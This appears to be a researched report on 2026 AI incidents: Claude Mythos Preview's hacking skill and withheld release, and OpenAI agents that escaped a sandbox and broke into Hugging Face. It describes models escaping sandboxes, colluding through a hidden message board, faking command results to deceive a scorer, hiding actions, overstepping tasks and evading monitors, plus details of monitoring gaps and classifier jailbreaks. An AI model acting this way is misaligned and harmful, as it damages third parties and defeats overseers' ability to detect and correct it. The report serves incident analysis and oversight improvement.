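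Avoiding the penalty may not be enough if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning anyway. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for it existed yet. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

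## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking skill and a withheld release

By February 2026 Anthropic had no hacking test hard enough for its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 February it gave its staff access to an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next few weeks, testers found that the model could discover serious flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, often without help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. Only selected organisations would get access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them defend important software.

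All this took six weeks. Users had discovered the faults of Bing chat and GPT-4o, but Anthropic's testers discovered Mythos Preview's jump in hacking skill while the company could still decide who would get the model.

### The size of the jump

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. In March Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using another model that was good at exploiting flaws too.

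*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox web browser. The table compares the two models on this and two other tests that Anthropic ran.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181, plus partial control in 29 more |
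| Complete takeovers of open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

In the system card, Anthropic describes the Firefox test as 250 trials. If all 181 exploits came from those trials, the model succeeded 72% of the time. But it was less versatile than this suggests, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what an attacker can reach. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

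Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark. The model solved every challenge in all ten attempts. The size of the jump is hard to judge from this score, because Opus 4.6 had already scored close to the maximum on tests of this kind.

The results on real software were more striking. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic found it, along with several dozen other problems, in about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

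Outsiders could not check most of these findings at first. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it had them in April. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

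Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these hacking skills, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. OpenAI had a similar experience when GPT-3 turned out to be able to write code, but that skill was much less dangerous.

### Could Anthropic have foreseen it?

Models were already getting better at hacking before Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of how quickly this length was doubling, both made before the institute tested Mythos Preview. The November 2025 estimate was every 8 months, and the February 2026 estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate would multiply the length by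 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9.

Mythos Preview exceeded both trends, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into one score. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, 7 months of extra progress would nearly triple the length of task a model could complete. This comparison is rough because AISI and Epoch AI measured different things.

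The Firefox result probably looked more sudden than the underlying improvement was. An exploit takes many steps and fails if any step is wrong, so a modest gain in accuracy per step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success, as it can on other long tasks.

By Anthropic's own index of general capability, its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the comparison period. The company attributed this to specific advances by its human researchers, though it kept the details secret. That explanation suggests why a trend line would have missed the jump, since a trend line can't anticipate a particular research advance.

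Anthropic's staff knew more than outsiders. Early training results suggested that the model would be very strong in general, and Opus 4.6 had already shown signs of hacking abilities sooner than the company expected. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect dangerous hacking skill fairly soon, but less reason to expect so much of it in its next model.

### A decision outside the written policy

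Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview, as Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card. Under the policy, the company assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It restricted the model mainly because of its hacking skill, for which the policy had no formal threshold.

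The decision to withhold the model reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but less well on its framework, which did not cover the danger that mattered most. Because the decision was voluntary, it set no binding rule and left outsiders with little to hold the company to, whereas a published threshold would have given them a standard. Under more commercial pressure, the same managers might have released the model without breaking any promise.

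Anthropic also published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model that was not generally available. The card gave outsiders a detailed account of a model that most of them could not test. If Anthropic had published system cards only for public releases, outsiders would have known less about its most capable model than about its other models.

### The 24-hour review

Before any of this testing, Anthropic had introduced another new procedure, this one for its own staff's use of new models. Until then, staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, the company worried that a misaligned model could damage its internal systems, so for 24 hours it allowed only a small group to test the model and kept it out of tools that let it act on its own, such as Claude Code.

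The group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. They found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. But the group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic's research leaders approved wider internal use.

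The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. It had not reached its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems. In another incident, when a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user.

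In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even at a rate of one in a million, testers would need about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one, so a one-day check would almost certainly miss the behavior.

Anthropic gave other reasons for the failure. Its automated tests could not realistically simulate very long working sessions, and a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary use. Because the deadline was short, people also focused on the most blatant problems. The company admitted it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally, and wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent".

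Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and planned to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff actually use. The review helped check for obvious danger, though monitoring everyday use revealed much more. But when staff discover a problem through monitoring, the model already has access to real systems.

### Defenders first

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to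 make the same requests as attackers.

Glasswing's partners had the job of repairing software before attackers got a model as capable as Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI's partners in 2019 had studied GPT-2's risks.

Carlini and colleagues based their case for this on the history of fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers helped attackers, as people had feared, but later became an important tool for defenders. The Anthropic team expected the same of powerful models. But attackers could benefit more in the short term if developers released such models carelessly, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start.

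By 22 May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress now depended on how quickly people could check, report and fix them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote that Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to open-source maintainers and that 97 of those, or about 6%, had a confirmed fix. If many of the reports were recent, the share may be low partly because maintainers had little time to fix the flaws.

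A head start does little good if maintainers cannot use it. Finding flaws faster than people can fix them also leaves a growing list of secret flaws that someone could steal or rediscover. Publishing a fix carries a risk too, because attackers can target anyone who has not installed it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, in one of Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

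### Moving engineers to security

Mythos Preview also changed how Anthropic protected itself. The model was now a target for well-resourced attackers, and the company's staff were using far more autonomous agents than its existing controls could handle. In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

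The teams cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that held model weights or customer data. They set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. They also improved monitoring so that staff could see unexpected behaviour as it happened.

This response was costly for a company competing to sell software, so it is better evidence of real concern than a public warning would be. But Anthropic focused on its own systems and overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July, it discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computers during such tests.

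### The sceptics' case

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also advertises the model's power. OpenAI had faced the same complaint about GPT-2. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported accusations of fearmongering and described two studies in which smaller models found similar flaws.

The best-known of these tests came from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight smaller or cheaper models. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once partners' credits ran out.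 The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

Fort argued that the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model. He also worried that Anthropic's message could discourage organisations from using tools already available and concentrate an important defence with one supplier.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay replying to the sceptics, objected that the small models had received detailed context and hints. This is a serious weakness in the tests, because much of the difficulty is finding a few dangerous lines in a huge program. Fort had acknowledged that his tests did not show a small model finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish. In a comment on the essay, he replied that people should judge AISLE by its record on real software, which he thought matched and sometimes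 surpassed Mythos's.

A later test by Fort weakened his case further. After a reader challenged him, he gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. A tool that raises so many false alarms would waste maintainers' time, although one model made no mistakes on either version of the code.

The sceptics have better evidence from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools.

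Glasswing's large totals don't show how much the new model itself contributed. Epoch AI counted serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that May's count was 262% above the 2025 average. Some of that increase might have happened with an older model, because the programme also brought a great deal of money and attention to the search.

AISI's tests offer stronger support for Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, none of which had been solved by any model before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no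 penalty for setting off alarms, so the test did not show that it could attack well-protected systems.

AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Some sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, yet its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, while others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests showed a clear gap between them in writing exploits.

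The sceptics were probably right that Mythos Preview was a smaller advance in finding flaws than Anthropic's announcement suggested. But the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks mattered more in the company's decision to hold it back. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability concerned them most, and the outside evidence for that jump is strong. Fort's results still matter for defenders because they suggest that many organisations outside Glasswing could have started finding flaws with cheaper models. Carlini and colleagues also recommended that defenders use public models such as Opus 4.6 without waiting.

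### From Mythos Preview to Fable and Mythos

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. This would bring Glasswing to about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The company wanted to release such a model to everyone, but wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

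A week later it released one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the company's safeguards were now robust enough. It had worked on them for months and had first tried new ones on Claude Opus 4.7, a model whose hacking skills it had experimented with reducing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June. But in April Anthropic had said only that it needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, not how well they had to work. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or the company had relaxed its requirements.

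The public got Claude Fable 5, which falls back to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for requests about hacking or biology. Glasswing members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the fallback for hacking. Anthropic also began keeping data from both models for 30 days, even for business customers, so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

This split let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities while restricting the most dangerous one. It depends heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them may be able to use abilities meant only for vetted defenders. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in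 time.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific reason, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that it had revealed only minor, known problems that other public models could also find.

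Only Anthropic's side of this dispute is public in any detail, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified. The alleged method shows why hacking safeguards are difficult to design. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a classifier that blocked every request to find flaws would also stop programmers from using the model to repair their own software. Both models were in use again by August.

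Other developers have also adopted restricted access. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners. Anthropic initially chose Glasswing's partners itself. On 6 October it launched an expanded programme that security teams can apply to join. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic announced that Glasswing's members would move into one of them. It will also cover future models, so the restricted access that Anthropic introduced for Mythos Preview is now a regular part of how it releases its strongest models.

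## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. Some of the models left their sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently trying to cheat on the test. They got in by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that other people had exposed online.

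OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It says the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI's customers were not affected. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, played a smaller part.

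OpenAI had not expected separate copies of its models to find each other, work together and attack a real company, though its staff had seen early signs of this behaviour for weeks. Hacking skill alone was no longer a surprise. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of it three months earlier, and OpenAI was running the test to measure it.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

The models were working as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps on their own. OpenAI intended to keep them apart, but they found a way to use a shared internal service as a message board. The table shows how many days passed between each event and 20 July, when OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in.

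| Date in 2026 | Event | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note asking other agents for a file | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees this and the message board | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue | 23 |
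| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use of the shared service knocks it out; OpenAI opens a security incident | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 4 |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity in its own network | 1 |

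The detection lag was nine days counted from the break-in, or 55 days counted from when staff first saw the behaviour. The longer figure is more informative because by late May OpenAI's staff had already seen agents messaging each other and using the internet without permission, and could have recognised that the sandbox was failing. Agents also began using other people's exposed Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI has no evidence connecting that activity to the July break-in, so it would be unfair to say that staff could have predicted the attack then.

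The technical report shows that some OpenAI employees knew about the message board. One team saw it in May. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the shared service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Early press accounts had suggested that OpenAI noticed nothing, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the board as unknown to the company's employees.

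OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, so the staff may have thought the models were just doing their task.

Eight days later, other evidence reached the leaders of incident response, who found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They shut it down, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker. According to OpenAI, these leaders did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a software fault. The company then resumed its hacking tests, and the agents were on the internet again within about a day.

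Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company had also used AI to detect and analyse it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts on OpenAI's internal network, which agents had continued to attack. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because of the break-in.

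OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in on its side before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started on the test never took part.

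The agents divided up the work, and a few assigned jobs to the others. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the board during the main phase joined in.

The scale surprised the investigators too. One wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that reports of agents "leaving notes" had sounded like a garbled description of something more ordinary.

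The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, and OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending it. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, about two days after the break-in began.

The investigators had unusually good access in some ways. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six. They took no payment, although OpenAI covered about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis.

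Their agreement with OpenAI also imposed serious limits:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's network were outside the agreement.
- They could not examine how the behaviour had developed in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the company had responded.
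- They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

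The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of why the company took so long to understand what they had done. Parts of that account, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, are quite believable because they embarrass the company.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether the agents' faked results reached the logs that OpenAI's monitors use. To hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, the agents developed ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found faked results in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%, though all the fakes they saw were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use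 a different record from the one the investigators received. If they use the same record, a model could in principle hide some of its actions from the monitors.

A fuller investigation would also need access to training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

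### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's technical report blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also describes how training had rewarded cheating, and notes that the usual safeguards were off. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack and retrieve a secret code as proof. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

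(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had let some of them work for far longer than its customers can run them, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start testing the limits of its sandbox and find the board.

ExploitGym may contain more impossible tasks than this. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that models cannot solve 30–40% of its tasks by the intended route, which would be at least 269 tasks. If that is right, OpenAI's models must have got answers to about 70 tasks in some other way. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only the code, not how the model got it. This is a problem because the test's results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs.

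The attack was also unnecessary, because the scorer checked only for a secret code. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate that code for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In July, OpenAI had said the models were looking for the task solutions. Some probably were, but the investigators' explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already generate the codes.

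OpenAI had accidentally rewarded cheating during training. In one case, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on. In one training run, agents communicated without authorisation about as often at the end as at the beginning, but serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

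This makes the slow response in May and June look more harmful. OpenAI was training the research model while agents were using the first message board and getting onto the internet. By not addressing this, the company may have taught the model to look for the same opportunities in July.

OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products for the hacking tests, because filters that block hacking would have hidden the skill it wanted to measure. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

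But this reason does not apply to monitoring, because a program that only reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alert doesn't change the test result. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents in this way, but it did not monitor these tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI apparently did not count a hacking test with the safeguards off as part of that work, perhaps because it trusted the sandbox.

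OpenAI had reported a small incident of the same kind two years earlier. Its 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, describes a hacking test in which a bug stopped the target program from starting. While looking for the cause, the model found a part of the testing system that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it showed an element of power-seeking, because the model had gained extra access when its original goal proved impossible. The model did not leave OpenAI's systems or harm anyone, but the incident already combined an impossible task, a persistent model and a weak point in the test environment.

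Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the company described pausing a different unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Stopping the models and pausing training

OpenAI's first problem was finding everything it needed to stop. On 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert, it began shutting down the hacking tests. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model and closely related models had stopped, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the research model. But on 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. OpenAI is now building tools that let staff stop every test of a given kind at once.

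It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems, tested them for weaknesses by attacking them, and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its report on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller ones were going ahead.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the measures part of a broader tightening of standards. The company was also worried about the hacking skill of its next model, Astra. Either the break-in or the concern about Astra could have justified a pause, and OpenAI has not said whether the break-in alone would have led to one.

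The pause required a sacrifice, as Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security had, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed it for that reason. But he objected that OpenAI still treated the matter as a practical engineering problem, and he doubted that even much better engineering would be enough for future models.

### New rules for isolation, monitoring and response

OpenAI no longer relies on a single barrier around its models. It now requires risky code to run on separate virtual machines, with two independent sets of controls on what each machine can reach. It also removed the shared service from this part of its research systems. This should make the same route much harder to use again, but the agents had already found new flaws to get around the early July repairs. OpenAI acknowledges this in its report and assumes that any one barrier may fail.

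The company also expanded its monitoring, which must now cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If its total computing power stays the same, the company can do about one sixth less work with its models (1 − 1/1.2). A reduction that large may explain why OpenAI had not monitored everything before.

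Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was less sympathetic. He told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier".

The most important change is probably a rule about when to pause work. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

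On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they did not think they had a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that nothing was wrong before continuing. Their investigation had found that something was wrong, so the rule would have required them to pause the test two weeks before the break-in, provided OpenAI had rated the alert as serious enough. The rule follows the same logic as the precautionary activations of 2025.

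Pausing the tests soon after the alert could also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen access to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Even if staff had taken an hour to pause the tests, they would have done so about 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

Finally, OpenAI is combining its response procedures for safety and security incidents, because it found that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for either. The new plan will define which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. This addresses the failure of early July, when the leaders handling the outage did not know what other staff had learned about the message board. In August, much of the plan was unfinished,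 and OpenAI was still working on a system to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI is also changing its training. It wants to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, or for asking what to do, and it is creating tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes address the causes more directly than monitoring does, but if OpenAI penalises models for writing about cheating, the models may learn to cheat without mentioning it, as happened in Google's accidental experiment with Gemini.

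### Would the new monitoring have raised the alarm sooner?

OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face's servers was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July, more than nine days before the one OpenAI actually received.

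The timing is plausible because the monitors would have had at least two days of suspicious behaviour to examine before the deadline. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the leak, and were using a message board later that day.

The agents were also very open about what they were doing. Within hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 of them were using it. A monitor with only a 5% chance of noticing each agent would have had a 92% chance of noticing at least one of the 50 if those chances were independent (1 − 0.95^50). They probably weren't, because a monitor that overlooks one such conversation may overlook similar ones. But even a fairly weak monitor would have had a good chance of finding something.

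There is still good reason to be cautious about the claim. OpenAI used the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current version includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident gives it an unfair advantage. A better test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had never seen.

OpenAI also didn't give a false alarm rate with its claim. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. With that workload, they might start dismissing alerts too quickly. The pausing rule would make hasty dismissals harder, but it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

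The new rule about pausing would probably have made more difference than the new monitors, at least in June. OpenAI already had an alert on 27 June, and its staff understood much of what had caused it. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

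The monitors also depend partly on models continuing to write their reasoning in a form others can understand. The agents in this incident did so, but the UK AI Security Institute's later findings suggest that developers cannot count on this in future models. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the company's claim. METR and Redwood Research could not check it because their agreement excluded assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

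## What Anthropic, Meta and others found when they checked their own tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. It looked at 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. The two victims Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

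Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Most of the incidents came from tests of hacking ability, so the skill surprised nobody, but the testers had not expected the models to use it on real people and companies.

### Six runs in 141,006

All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. As OpenAI had done, Anthropic had turned off the filters that its products use to block hacking.

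The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts after the runs ended. Sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

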